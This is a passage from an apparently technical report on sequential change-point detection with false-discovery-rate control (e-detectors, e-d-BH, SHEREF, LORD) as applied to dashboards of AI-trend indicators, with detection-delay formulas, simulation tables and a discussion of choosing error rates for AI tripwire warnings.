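Textbooks usually give CUSUM on a logarithmic scale, where the chart adds s − ½ each month and resets to zero if the total would be negative. On this scale, the five values are 0, 0, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.4.

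Halme and Koivunen simulated both charts with thresholds set so that each gave a false alarm after 1,000 observations on average. Delays were longest when the break came at the first observation. CUSUM detected those breaks faster, while SR was faster for later ones. A team that starts with well-established trends probably cares more about later breaks.

### From charts to e-detectors

An SR value of 25.6 is weaker evidence than an e-value of 25.6. The SR chart starts a new product every month and adds the products together. While nothing has changed, each product has an expected value of at most one, so the expected value of the sum can be as high as 5 by month 5.

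*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) turns this property into a definition. An *e-detector* is a non-negative running value that starts at zero. As long as nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of readings up to that time. SR meets this condition because it starts one product per reading. CUSUM also meets it because the largest product can't exceed their sum.

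The definition limits how often false alarms occur. Suppose the team raises an alarm when the e-detector reaches b. Its value is then at least b, and its expected value is at most the expected wait, so the expected wait for a false alarm is at least b readings. The same threshold works for both charts, and SR is never below CUSUM, so SR never raises an alarm later than CUSUM. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend SR unless the team knows the series' ordinary behavior well enough to calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM.

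An alarm rule can have a long average run length, the average wait before a false alarm, and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm in month 1 half the time and in month 479 otherwise has an average run length of 240 months. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that an e-detector with a threshold cannot behave this way. If the threshold is b, the chance of a false alarm within t readings is at most t/b, so with monthly readings a threshold of 240 keeps the chance to at most 10% over 24 months. The bound also holds when the team chooses the end date from the data, with t replaced by the expected number of readings. The paper also proves the converse, that any alarm rule that meets this bound for every such end date is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold.

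Ramdas also allows the team to count readings instead of months. A quarterly series such as chip sales has only eight readings in 24 months, so a threshold of 80 gives it the same 10% limit. The team has to know before each month begins whether a reading is due.

The monthly factor L in an e-detector can be any non-negative quantity whose average, given the past, is at most one while the series is unchanged, so it doesn't have to be a likelihood ratio. Dandapanthula and Ramdas use a factor of 1.5 when a reading is above its forecast and 0.5 when it is below. This is valid whenever errors in either direction are equally likely, whatever their size. In the five-month example, it gives an SR value of 9.7 instead of 25.6, but the team no longer needs to know the standard deviation. A running benchmark record would still not meet this condition, because it stays flat in many months and then jumps.

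For quantities with known limits, Shin and colleagues give an e-detector that needs no model of how the readings vary. They applied it to the points margin of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin would exceed 80 points. The e-detector was designed to detect a rise in the average margin from −1 or less to more than 1. With a threshold of 1,000 games, it signaled this rise during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. Benchmark scores also have known limits, 0% and 100%, although forecasts of them must still account for the ceiling.

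### e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni

The team is running forty e-detectors, so it needs a threshold that accounts for their number. Dandapanthula and Ramdas apply the e-BH rule to the e-detector values and call the result e-d-BH. Each month the team updates the SR value of every series, finds the largest r for which the r-th largest value is at least K/(αr), and flags the r series with the largest values.

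Here α limits the error over patience, which is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. For an FDR of at most 10% over 24 months, α is 0.10/24, which makes the threshold 9,600/r. A single alarm requires an SR value of at least 9,600, two alarms require at least 4,800 each, and four require at least 2,400 each. After a break of one standard deviation, a series that accumulates evidence at the average rate takes well over a year to reach 9,600.

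e-d-Bonferroni uses the threshold K/α for every series, which is 9,600 at the same level. Suppose the four largest values in one month are 11,000, 5,200, 2,900 and 2,500, and the rest are below 500. e-d-BH flags all four series and e-d-Bonferroni only the first. In return, e-d-Bonferroni limits the expected *number* of false flags to 0.10 in a report made within the 24 months.

The proof for e-d-BH starts like the one for e-BH, which shows that the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the unchanged series' values. At the moment of the report, each of those values has an expected value of at most the expected monitoring time. There are at most K of them, so

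FDR ≤ α × expected monitoring time.

Dividing both sides by the expected monitoring time shows that the error over patience is at most α, no matter how the team chose its reporting date. For e-d-Bonferroni, the same steps limit the expected number of false flags instead of their share.

The argument only adds up averages, so it holds even if the series move together. But each monthly factor has to average at most one given the past of *all* the series, and a supplier's early figures can violate this condition, as an earlier example showed. The proof also counts a series only until it breaks, so if half the forty series broke after 12 months, the limit for a report in month 24 would be 7.5% instead of 10%.

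Quarterly series lower the threshold in the same way. If twenty of the forty series are quarterly, the dashboard collects 640 readings in 24 months instead of 960. If the team counts readings instead of months, it can use a threshold of 6,400/r and keep the 10% limit.

A team that doesn't want to set an end date can give the product that starts in month j a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)). Because these weights add up to one, Dandapanthula and Ramdas can prove an FDR limit at every stopping time without dividing by monitoring time. With a 10% target, the threshold is then 400/r, and the product that starts in month j must be j(j + 1) times that threshold to reach it alone. For a first alarm, that product must reach 8,000 if the break is in month 4, which is less than 9,600, and 62,400 if the break is in month 12.

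If the team only wants to know whether at least one series has had a lasting change, it can add up all forty values and raise one alarm when the total reaches 9,600. Moderate evidence from ten benchmarks can then trigger an alarm that none of them would trigger alone, but the team won't know which series changed.

### Gandy and Lau's rule for series that recover

*Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) presents a chart designed with hospitals in mind. A factory can stop a faulty machine and reset its chart after an alarm, but a hospital with worsening results goes on treating patients and may later improve. The chart therefore keeps running after an alarm, and its value has a ceiling so that it can fall quickly once the problem ends.

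In the paper's example, a series is abnormal from observation 20 to 60. The chart with a ceiling signals from 33 to 66. Without the ceiling, it keeps signaling until 86. A chart that restarts after each alarm signals at 33, 37, 49 and 56, and does not show when the problem ended. Monitoring AI chip orders for a temporary surge would also call for a chart with a ceiling.

Each month, the team calculates a p-value for each series, which is the probability that its chart would be at least as high as it is now if the series had not changed. The team then runs Benjamini–Hochberg on all the p-values for that month. Gandy and Lau prove that this limits FDR at each fixed date if the series are independent and the team knows the distribution of readings when nothing has changed.

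Gandy and Lau's proof covers two definitions of a false alarm: an alarm on a series that has never changed, and an alarm on a series that has behaved normally since its chart last stood at zero. Readers would probably prefer a third definition, an alarm on a series that is normal today, but Gandy and Lau point out that their rule doesn't limit that error. In their illustration, the alarm continues for six observations after the series has recovered.

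### Bayesian rules and the guess they need

A Bayesian rule starts from an assumption about how often breaks occur and calculates the probability that each series has already broken. Nitzan, Halme and Koivunen (2020), in *Bayesian Methods for Multiple Change-Point Detection with Reduced Communication*, show that the team can then control FDR by comparing each probability with a single threshold, which doesn't depend on the number of series. For example, to limit FDR to 10%, the team flags every series whose probability of having broken is at least 90%.

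Let ρ be the assumed chance that an unbroken series breaks in a given month. The odds that a series has broken follow a rule much like SR:

new odds = L × (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

When ρ is small, the odds of a break are close to ρ times the SR value. In the example, two breaks a year across the forty series mean a ρ of 1/240, and the five readings that gave an SR value of 25.6 lead to a 10% probability of a break. If the team instead assumes that each series breaks about once in two years, ρ is 1/24 and the same readings lead to a 55% probability.

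The FDR limit is therefore an average over the assumed pattern of breaks. Nitzan and colleagues also assume that the series are independent and that their behavior before and after a break is known. They warn that their rules don't guarantee the FDR limit if the model is wrong.

### When series join or leave

A dashboard of AI indicators changes over time, as benchmarks reach their ceilings and harder ones replace them. Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, built a procedure called SHEREF for monitoring a changing set of series. It has three steps:

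1. Update the SR value of every series that has a reading this month, and leave the others as they are.
2. Divide each value by t, the number of months since monitoring began.
3. Apply e-BH to the results, with K set to the largest number of series that can be active at once.

K does not grow as the team replaces old series. If the dashboard never has more than 40 active series, K stays at 40 even after the team has followed 100 in total. At most 40 series start a new product each month, so after t months the SR values of all unchanged series have an expected total of at most 40t. Dividing by t gives a bound of 40, which is all the e-BH proof requires.

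The team may choose which series are active based on past readings and past alarms, but not on the reading about to arrive. It can therefore retire a benchmark once its score has passed 85%, but it can't drop a series because someone has already seen this month's disappointing score. A series added later also starts at a disadvantage, because the team divides its SR value by the age of the dashboard rather than the age of the series.

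With forty series and a 10% target, SHEREF's threshold for the SR values is 400t/r, which is 4,800/r in month 12 and reaches e-d-BH's threshold of 9,600/r in month 24. SHEREF can raise alarms earlier during the first two years because its threshold is lower, but Lee and colleagues prove its FDR limit only for fixed dates. Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran SHEREF on 100 unchanged series with a 5% target, and its report at the first alarm was false in 5.9% of runs. Nobody has shown that the excess stays this small in other settings. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove e-d-BH's limit only for a fixed set of series, but the argument about forty new products a month should apply to e-d-BH too.

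Lee and colleagues tested SHEREF on 100 active series over 30 periods, replacing every flagged series with a new one. Breaks shifted a series by three standard deviations, and all series shared some noise. With a 10% target, SHEREF's highest FDR in any period was 1.3%, so the rule was much stricter than necessary. Over the whole run, 21% of the series it left unflagged had already changed. A boosted version, which uses the known distribution of the evidence to enlarge the e-values, lowered this to 11% but raised the FDR to 8.1%. The boost requires readings that are independent over time and positively dependent across series. In each period of this simulation, one in ten unbroken series broke, so the results are weak evidence about dashboards where breaks are rare.

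### What the first report contains

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested six rules in the simulations of 100 independent series cited earlier, and judged each by its first report. Each setting had 3,000 runs of up to 400 observations and a 5% target. In some runs nothing changed, and in others 50 series broke together at observation 101 or 251. A break raised a series' average reading by half a standard deviation.

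The comparison includes both versions of Gandy and Lau's rule described earlier, one at 5% on each date and the other at 5% divided by 400 (time-adjusted). It also includes two Bayesian rules that both assumed half of the series would eventually break, after 100 observations on average. The table gives the FDR of the first report and the average number of real breaks that report contained.

| Rule | FDR, no breaks | FDR, breaks at 101 | Real breaks reported | FDR, breaks at 251 | Real breaks reported |
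|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1 | 2.1% | 2.0 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.1 | 2.0% | 1.1 |
| Gandy–Lau | 90.6% | 62% | 1.2 | 82% | 0.6 |
| Gandy–Lau, time-adjusted | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| MD-FDR (Bayesian) | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0 | 2.5% | 1.8 |
| Posterior LFDR (Bayesian) | 94.9% | 69% | 0.4 | 92% | 0.1 |

Even the good rules found only about two of the 50 real breaks in their first report, because they issue it as soon as the strongest evidence crosses its threshold. The first report is therefore a poor guide to how many series have changed.

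The time-adjusted Gandy–Lau rule made the fewest false reports but took longer to detect changes. When 50 series broke, its first report came an average of 38 or 39 observations after the break, compared with 29 for e-d-BH. When ten series broke, the averages were about 52 and 41, respectively. With monthly readings, 29 observations take nearly two and a half years.

Both Bayesian rules used the same wrong assumption about breaks, but only Posterior LFDR failed badly. For a lone alarm, MD-FDR requires a probability of at least 99.95% that the series has broken, because it divides the 5% target by the number of series (100). Posterior LFDR requires only 95% and relies on the assumed frequency of breaks to guard against false alarms on the other 99 series.

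When the breaks did follow the assumed pattern, posterior LFDR did very well, with an FDR of 3.8% and a first report an average of 26 observations after the first break. e-d-BH took 53 observations and made no false reports in 3,000 runs. The time-adjusted Gandy–Lau rule took 48, so e-d-BH was no longer faster than that rule when breaks were scattered over time.

### Heavy tails, shared noise and counts

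Real series move together and often have occasional extreme readings. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested both features by adding heavy-tailed noise to 100 series, which were independent in one version and had a correlation of 0.5 in the other. At observation 101, 20 of the series shifted by 0.45 or 0.9 standard deviations. The e-detectors used only whether each reading was above or below its forecast, so no single extreme reading could trigger an alarm.

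In both versions, FDR stayed well below the 5% target throughout. e-d-BH flagged more of the changed series than e-d-Bonferroni at most dates, because the larger shifts crossed the threshold first and lowered it for the smaller ones. By observation 400, both rules had flagged nearly all the changed series. Each rule had a false flag at observation 200 in about one of the 1,500 runs without breaks.

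Another simulation used counts whose average depended on the previous count, on dashboards of 20, 100 and 500 series. When half the series changed, e-d-BH had detected nearly the same share of the changed series by observation 200 on dashboards of every size. When a tenth changed, its share fell slightly on larger dashboards, and e-d-Bonferroni's fell more. Changes in series with low counts often went undetected, because each observation contained little evidence.

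The correlated test is encouraging for AI indicators, but its shared noise was drawn afresh at every observation. Forecast errors for AI series, such as chip performance, can persist for several quarters. The simulated counts did depend on earlier ones, but the e-detectors used the exact form of that dependence.

### Repeated breaks, old alarms and wrong models

A limit on error over patience allows each series only one break and covers only the current flags. If growth in chip sales slows in March and again in October, the SR value is already high after the first break, so it won't reveal the second. To detect it, the team would have to fit a new trend and restart the chart. The team could treat the restarted series as a new one that joins after the old one leaves, which SHEREF permits at fixed dates, if the forecasts from the new trend are valid.

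A log of past flags can be much less accurate than the current list. In an extreme case, nine series have real breaks, and each monthly list contains those nine plus one unchanged series, a different one each month. Every monthly list is 10% false, but after a year a log of all flags contains nine real breaks and twelve false ones.

The theory of detection delay assumes that the team knows the size of the break. A wrong guess doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it can make the chart miss a small break completely. A chart designed for a shift of one standard deviation gains evidence on average only if the real shift is more than half that size, and below that its products tend to shrink. Shin and colleagues recommend averaging e-detectors designed for different sizes, because the average is also a valid e-detector. With three sizes in equal shares, the best-suited one needs at most three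 times as much evidence as it would alone.

A wrong estimate of the scatter does cause false alarms. If the team underestimates the standard deviation by as much as in the earlier chip example (0.05 instead of 0.06), the expected SR value of an unchanged series after 24 months is about 990 instead of 24, and the 10% limit on FDR no longer holds. The version that uses only the direction of each forecast error avoids this problem, but a forecast that is consistently too low will cause false alarms there too.

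## What each correction costs in detection delay

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. The added delay depends on the size of the break, μ, which is the number of standard deviations by which the break shifts each later reading. It depends even more on whether the team tests each reading separately or accumulates evidence across readings. All delays below count the first reading after the break as one.

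### Testing one reading at a time

Suppose one of the forty monthly series breaks permanently and the team runs a one-sided test on each new reading. The test has the same chance p of detecting the break each month, so the average wait is 1/p months. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm when a reading is more than 1.64 standard deviations above its forecast. A break with μ = 3 puts 91% of readings above that threshold, so the average wait is 1.1 months.

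The table gives the average wait in months at three levels. The stricter two are Bonferroni corrections, one allowing a 5% chance of any false alarm in a month and the other a 10% chance over 24 months.

| Size of shift (μ) | Level 0.05 (uncorrected) | Level 0.00125 (5% a month) | Level 0.0001 (10% over 24 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 23 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 46 | 296 |

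For a large break, the monthly correction adds less than one month to the detection delay. For a break with μ = 1, it lengthens the average wait from about four months to almost four years. At the level of 0.00125, a reading has to be 3.02 standard deviations above its forecast, so a shift of one standard deviation triggers an alarm only when random variation adds about two more. Half of these breaks are detected within 32 months, but one in ten takes more than 106.

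Adding series lengthens the delay. Under the same monthly correction, detecting a break with μ = 1 would take 77 months with eighty series, compared with 46 months with forty.

### A rule of thumb for accumulating detectors

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts (SR) charts, which accumulate evidence over successive readings, have much shorter delays for small breaks. A simple formula gives the approximate number of readings they need:

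delay ≈ 2 ln(threshold) / μ².

The formula follows from the likelihood ratio. For a reading x standard deviations above its forecast, the logarithm of the ratio is μx − μ²/2. After the break, x averages μ, so each reading adds μ²/2 to the logarithm on average. After n readings, the product of ratios that starts at the break has a logarithm of about nμ²/2, and it reaches the threshold when this logarithm equals ln(threshold).

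Halme and Koivunen give the general result behind this. When the average run length (ARL) is long, no rule can have a worst-case average delay much below ln(ARL) divided by the average log evidence per reading, which is μ²/2 here. They also simulated both charts for a shift of half a standard deviation. Plotted against ln(ARL), the delays formed a straight line with a slope of 8, which matches the formula. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore added about 18 readings to the delay.

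For the forty-series team, with a 10% error limit over 24 months, the formula gives these delays in months:

| Correction | Threshold | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for the number of series | 240 | 44 | 11 | 2.7 |
| Bonferroni, or BH when one series breaks | 9,600 | 73 | 18 | 4.6 |
| BH when ten series break together | 960 | 55 | 14 | 3.4 |

The uncorrected charts detect changes fastest, but each may have a 10% chance of a false alarm over the 24 months. If forty independent charts each had that chance, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 98.5%.

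Correcting for forty series multiplies the threshold by 40, which adds 7.4 months at μ = 1. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, monitoring forty more series would add only 1.4 months. Tightening the error limit from 10% to 1% would add 4.6 months.

These are typical delays, and an unlucky run of readings can make them much longer. For a single break with μ = 1, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove a bound that gives an 80% chance of flagging the break within 50 months, and a sharper formula in their appendix lowers this to 28. Even with the typical delay of 18 months, a team with a 24-month plan will probably not be able to name the series that changed before the plan ends if growth changes after about month 6.

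The formula also assumes that the team designed its chart for the actual size of the shift, μ. If the chart is designed for a shift of d, each reading adds dμ − d²/2 to the log evidence on average. A chart designed for a shift of 1 takes about 6 months to detect a shift of 2, compared with 4.6 months for a chart designed for 2. For a shift of 0.6, it takes 92 months instead of 51. Averaging detectors designed for three sizes limits the delay caused by a wrong design size and adds at most 2.2 months at μ = 1.

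### How well the formula fits simulations

Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured the delay of several rules, defined as the number of observations until a rule flagged at least 80% of the changed series at the same time. They used the same setup as for the first reports (100 series, 400 observations and a 5% error limit) but kept monitoring after the first alarm. Either 10 or 50 series shifted by half a standard deviation at observation 101. The estimates in the table come from the formula, using each rule's threshold when it flags 80% of the changed series.

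| Rule | Chance of any false alarm if nothing changes | 10 changed: estimate | 10 changed: simulated | 50 changed: estimate | 50 changed: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SR charts | 97% | 72 | 61 | 72 | 68 |
| SHEREF | 6% | 86 | 77 | 73 | 68 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 92 | 85 | 79 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 109 | 104 | 109 | 112 |

The estimates are within 20% of the simulated delays and usually a little too long. One likely reason is that SR adds up products from many starting dates, while the formula counts only the product that starts at the break.

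Correcting for 100 series with e-d-BH added 24 observations to the detection delay when ten series changed and 9 when fifty did. e-d-Bonferroni added 43 and 44 observations in the same two cases. With fifty changes, the fortieth series flagged under e-d-BH needs a fortieth of the evidence that e-d-Bonferroni requires from every series. Fifty observations after the change, e-d-BH had flagged about 40% of the changed series and e-d-Bonferroni about 13%.

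SHEREF was faster than e-d-BH because of its lower early threshold, but its guarantee covers only fixed reporting dates.

Identifying most of the changed series also takes much longer than issuing a first report. With fifty changes, e-d-BH needed 77 observations instead of 29.

For large breaks, every correction adds little delay. Lee and colleagues simulated breaks that shifted a series by three standard deviations, and counted every reading at which a changed series was still unflagged. SHEREF accumulated 466 such readings with a 10% target and 547 with a 5% target, or about 0.59 and 0.72 readings per flag. Halving the target thus added 0.13 readings per flag, and the formula predicts 0.15.

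### The shortest possible delay

Dandapanthula and Ramdas also ask whether a cleverer rule could name changed series sooner. They consider every rule whose error over patience for FDR is at most α, on independent series with bell-curve noise. For each rule they take the worst average delay over all sets of changed series, all dates of change and all earlier readings. As α approaches zero, the smallest worst-case delay that any rule can achieve approaches

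2 ln(1/α) / μ².

Both e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni reach this limit, so no rule can beat them by more than a vanishing fraction when α is very small.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, a certain group of series has changed. The second is identical except that one series in the group, say chip sales, has not changed. The other series look the same in both worlds, so they cannot help tell the two apart. A rule that flags chip sales quickly in the first world but not too often in the second must therefore rely on evidence from chip sales alone, which grows by only μ²/2 per reading.

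The number of series doesn't appear in the limit because the result holds it fixed while α shrinks, but it still affects the delay at practical values of α. With the forty-series team's α of 0.10/24, the limit formula gives a delay of 11 months at μ = 1, while Bonferroni's full threshold gives 18. The result therefore doesn't show which of the two rules is better for a real dashboard.

A constant threshold also detects late breaks as quickly as early ones, while rules that limit error without an end date take longer to detect late breaks. If a series breaks in month 60 with μ = 1, e-d-BH at the 24-month setting still takes about 18 months to detect it, but by then its limit on FDR has risen to 32%. SHEREF takes 21 months and keeps its 10% limit at each fixed date. The weighted version of e-BH takes 28 months and limits FDR at every stopping time for as long as monitoring lasts.

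Planning for a longer period delays detection much less than having no end date. If the team had set its e-d-BH threshold for 78 months from the start, it would have caught the same break in 21 months with a 10% limit.

### Under LORD, the delay depends on the last alarm

LORD tests one reading at a time, so it takes a very long time to detect small, lasting breaks. Its delays also depend on the history of the whole dashboard. In the simple version that Chen and Arias-Castro study, the test level depends only on how many tests have passed since the last alarm on any series.

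Suppose each alarm adds 0.05 to the budget, and the team divides the budget among tests using Javanmard and Montanari's slowly decreasing weights. One series has shifted by three standard deviations, and the team tests it last each month.

| Months since the last alarm | Test level | Chance of catching the break that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.00002 | 13% |
| 6 | 0.000008 | 10% |
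| 12 | 0.000004 | 7% |

Under LORD, the team has a 50% chance of detecting a break within five months if it happens just after an alarm, and within about eleven months if it happens a year after the last alarm. A Bonferroni correction that splits a 10% error rate evenly over a year's 480 tests would reach the same chance in two months in either case. For a shift of one standard deviation, the chance of detecting it under LORD is 0.2% in the first month after an alarm and 0.03% after a year.

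An alarm on another series restarts the schedule, so a break in chip sales may be detected sooner if a benchmark has just triggered an alarm, even a false one. Testing order also matters, because the first test after an alarm has a nearly 60% chance of catching this break, compared with 19% for the fortieth.

The average number of tests from one alarm to the next is

1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …,

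where pₖ is the chance that the k-th test after an alarm raises the next one. Each term is the probability that the stretch without an alarm lasts at least that long. Javanmard and Montanari use a sum of this kind to put a lower bound on LORD's power and to guide their choice of weights. When real breaks are rare, every pₖ is small, and the stretches can last for years.

In other versions of LORD, such as LORD++, the level depends on more than the date of the last alarm. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that in LORD 3 the level also depends on the wealth the team held at that alarm. If a run of alarms had left the team with a wealth of 0.15 instead of 0.05, its chance of catching the break in the first month would be 27% instead of 19%. Javanmard and Montanari show by simulation that LORD 3 limits FDR, but their proof covers only the versions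 in which an extra alarm never lowers a later level.

### One alarm for the whole dashboard

A team that only wants to know whether any series has changed can often find out much sooner by pooling evidence across series. If ten independent series each shift by one standard deviation, together they add 5 to the log evidence each month, compared with 0.5 for a single series. A team that knew in advance which ten to watch could reach an evidence threshold of 240 in about a month.

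In practice the team doesn't know which series will change. To handle this, Halme and Koivunen describe running a detector for every possible group of series and giving each group a share of the total weight. Forty series contain about 850 million groups of ten, so the right group's product must be that many times larger to reach the same threshold. Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of that factor, it is about 5 months, compared with 14 for naming all ten series under BH. Running so many detectors is impractical, but the review describes substitutes that need less computation, such as adding up the log-scale CUSUM values of all the series.

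The advantage disappears if only one series breaks, because there are forty possible groups of one. The threshold becomes 9,600 and the delay becomes 18 months, the same as for naming the series.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared e-d-BH with three rules that raise a single alarm without identifying which series changed. They monitored 50 independent series and tuned every rule to an ARL of about 1,000 observations. The table shows the average number of observations from the change to the first alarm.

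| Rule | Shift 0.4, 5 changed | Shift 0.4, 25 changed | Shift 0.75, 5 changed | Shift 0.75, 25 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH (names series) | 44 | 27 | 16 | 10 |
| Sum of CUSUMs | 37 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| Xie–Siegmund | 34 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Chan | 44 | 9 | 11 | 4 |

When half the series changed, the single alarms came about three times as fast. When five changed, they were modestly faster, except that Chan's rule was no faster for the smaller shift. Rules with the same ARL also differed in how often they raised an alarm before the change. With 25 shifts of 0.4, the Xie–Siegmund and Chan rules did so in about 9% of runs, compared with about 3% for e-d-BH and the sum of CUSUMs.

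The best rule also depends on how many series change. In simulations by Halme and Koivunen with 100 series, the Xie–Siegmund and Chan rules were among the fastest when very few series changed. A rule that estimates all the shifts jointly did better as more series changed. A team choosing a rule would have to guess how many series will change.

Shared noise is the larger problem for AI indicators, because multiplying the evidence from ten benchmarks can count one unusual model ten times. An alarm based on the sum of the forty SR values stays valid when series move together. But ten series would each need a value of 960 to reach its threshold of 9,600, and e-d-BH would already flag all ten at that point. Most of the speed of a single alarm therefore comes from assuming that the series are independent.

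A single alarm also doesn't justify picking out the most striking chart afterwards and naming that series.

### Reading more often

The formula gives the delay in readings, so a break in a quarterly series takes three times as many months to detect as an equally large break in a monthly one. In the invented chip example, a rise in annual growth from 2.5-fold to fourfold shifts each quarterly reading by one standard deviation. If half the dashboard's series are quarterly, the threshold is 6,400, and the team needs about 17.5 quarters, or more than four years, to identify the series. For the team to detect a change within a year, annual growth would have to jump to about 6.6-fold or stop entirely.

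More frequent figures help only if each one brings new information. Suppose the noise in a survey series is sampling error, and every round uses a fresh sample of firms. If the team reads its forty series twice a month instead of once, with sampling error of the same size each time, the threshold doubles to 19,200 but the evidence accumulates twice as fast, so the delay at μ = 1 falls from 18 months to about 10.

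The result is different if growth itself fluctuates independently from week to week. Splitting a month into four weeks then divides the shift in each reading by 4 but the scatter only by 2. Each weekly reading therefore carries a quarter of the monthly evidence, and four of them together provide no more than one monthly reading. Weekly readings may let the team see an alarm a few weeks earlier because the team no longer waits for the end of the month, but evidence of a change in growth doesn't accumulate any faster.

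If the team treats copies of old data as new, the limits on false alarms no longer hold. For example, suppose it uses a quarterly reading for each of the three months and multiplies the three likelihood ratios. At μ = 1, the product for an unchanged series then averages 20 instead of 1.

Overlapping data cause a milder version of this problem. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, study daily tests that use smartphone data to detect changes in patients' behavior. Each test looks for a change within the past seven days, so successive tests share most of their data. In their simulations with one measurement a day, testing at the 5% level gave at least one false alarm in 18% of one-week periods and 31% of two-week periods. Independent tests would have given 30% and 51%.

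A Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this overlap, so it is stricter than necessary. With a target of false alarms in 20% of weeks, it produced them in only 9% of simulated weeks and caught a one-standard-deviation shift 40% of the time. Martin and colleagues instead simulated many unchanged series, recorded the smallest p-value in each week, and set the cutoff so that 20% of those weeks would trigger an alarm. This raised the detection rate to 66%.

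Extending the period to two weeks with the same 20% target required a stricter cutoff, and the detection rate fell to 57% even though the method had twice as many days to find the shift. The likely reason is that the shift came on the first day, and after a week the tests no longer covered that day. Simulating the cutoff also requires a correct model of how a series behaves without a shift, which is hard to build from a short AI series.

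Frequent readings of Epoch AI's capabilities index add especially little information, because its record score changes only when a better model comes out or Epoch revises the scores. Checking it daily instead of monthly would require about thirty times as many tests and provide almost no additional evidence.

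## Choosing the error rate for a warning function and checking the rule

How much delay a team should accept depends on what it does with its alarms. If an analyst only spends an afternoon rechecking the data after an alarm, the alarms can be wrong most of the time and still be worth having. A company that would halt a training run in response to an alarm needs much stronger evidence.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

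Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, B the net benefit of acting on a true alarm, and C the cost of acting on a false one. On average, acting brings p × B − (1 − p) × C, while ignoring the alarm brings nothing. Acting is therefore better when

p > C / (B + C).

If B is nine times C, a 10% chance that the alarm is true is enough. If B and C are equal, the alarm has to be more likely true than false.

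Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, applies the same principle to *tripwires*, AI capabilities that would oblige a developer to take costly precautions. The precautions should in principle reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including any delay to useful applications. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage. At those stakes, the break-even probability can be very low. If responding to a false alarm cost $1 billion and responding to a true one saved $99 billion, acting would break even at a 1% chance that the alarm was true.

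The break-even probability differs from an FDR target because it applies to each alarm separately, so even the weakest alarm on the list has to meet it. FDR averages over the whole list, and the strong alarms pull that average below the weakest alarm's own probability of being false.

The table shows the difference for the forty-series team, which has two real breaks in 480 tests a year. As before, each break shows up in one reading, and a test at the 5% level would catch it 80% of the time. Each row uses the test level at which the weakest alarm just breaks even.

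| Benefit of a true alarm | Break-even probability | Test level | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | False share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × C | 10% | 0.005 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 70% |
| Equal to C | 50% | 0.0003 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 26% |
| C / 9 | 90% | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 5% |

When B is nine times C, 70% of the alarms on the best list are false. A team that aimed for a false share of 10% would have to test at a significance level of about 0.00005 and would catch only 0.2 breaks a year. Its net gain would fall from 6.6 × C a year to 1.8 × C. Even on that stricter list, the weakest alarm would have about a 21% chance of being false.

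These figures depend on a guess about how often series break. If one series breaks per year instead of two, the weakest alarm in the first row is 5% likely to be true and no longer worth acting on. C may also change, because people who have investigated several false alarms may respond more slowly to the next one.

### Matching the error rate to the job

Limiting FWER is most justified for public warnings. One false warning can leave the team without the credibility it needs for the next one, and true warnings issued in the same year may not restore it. Robertson and colleagues note that clinical trials also use FWER more commonly than FDR, because they test relatively few hypotheses and must meet regulatory requirements.

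But a low FWER doesn't make each warning reliable. If the forty-series team tests every reading at 0.0002, its chance of any false alarm in a year is about 10%. The team can expect 0.10 false alarms and 0.36 true ones a year, so about one warning in five is false. It also misses more than four breaks out of five, which is hard to defend if a missed break would be a disaster.

A limit on PFER, the expected number of false alarms, is more useful to a team with fixed staff hours. Suppose that clearing up a false alarm takes three days and the team can spare 36 days a year. It can handle 12 false alarms, which allows it to test at 0.025. The team doesn't need to guess how often series break. A target for the average run length (ARL) would express the same limit as a waiting time. PFER limits the workload only on average, and when series move together, most of a year's false alarms can land in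 one month. The limit also doesn't ensure that the work is worthwhile. In this example, the team would find on average 1.4 real breaks among more than 13 alarms.

FDR suits a list of alarms that someone will investigate in full, because the share of false alarms is then the share of work wasted. Robertson and colleagues consider it the default for most users, citing its long history, wide use in fields like genetics, and intuitive meaning. But it gives little more freedom than FWER on a dashboard with few breaks. Robertson and colleagues think limiting exceedance makes more sense when tests are few or strongly correlated. They add that newer bounds for independent tests let the user choose the exceedance threshold after looking at the alarms.

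Error over patience suits teams that publish when they find something to report in the data. Its drawback is that the permitted error grows with the expected monitoring time. That allowance is open to question, since a reader who acts on a false report loses as much after four years of monitoring as after four months.

### A loose first test and a strict second one

A team can use more than one error rate. It can flag series internally with a loose test and publish only those that a strict test confirms on later readings.

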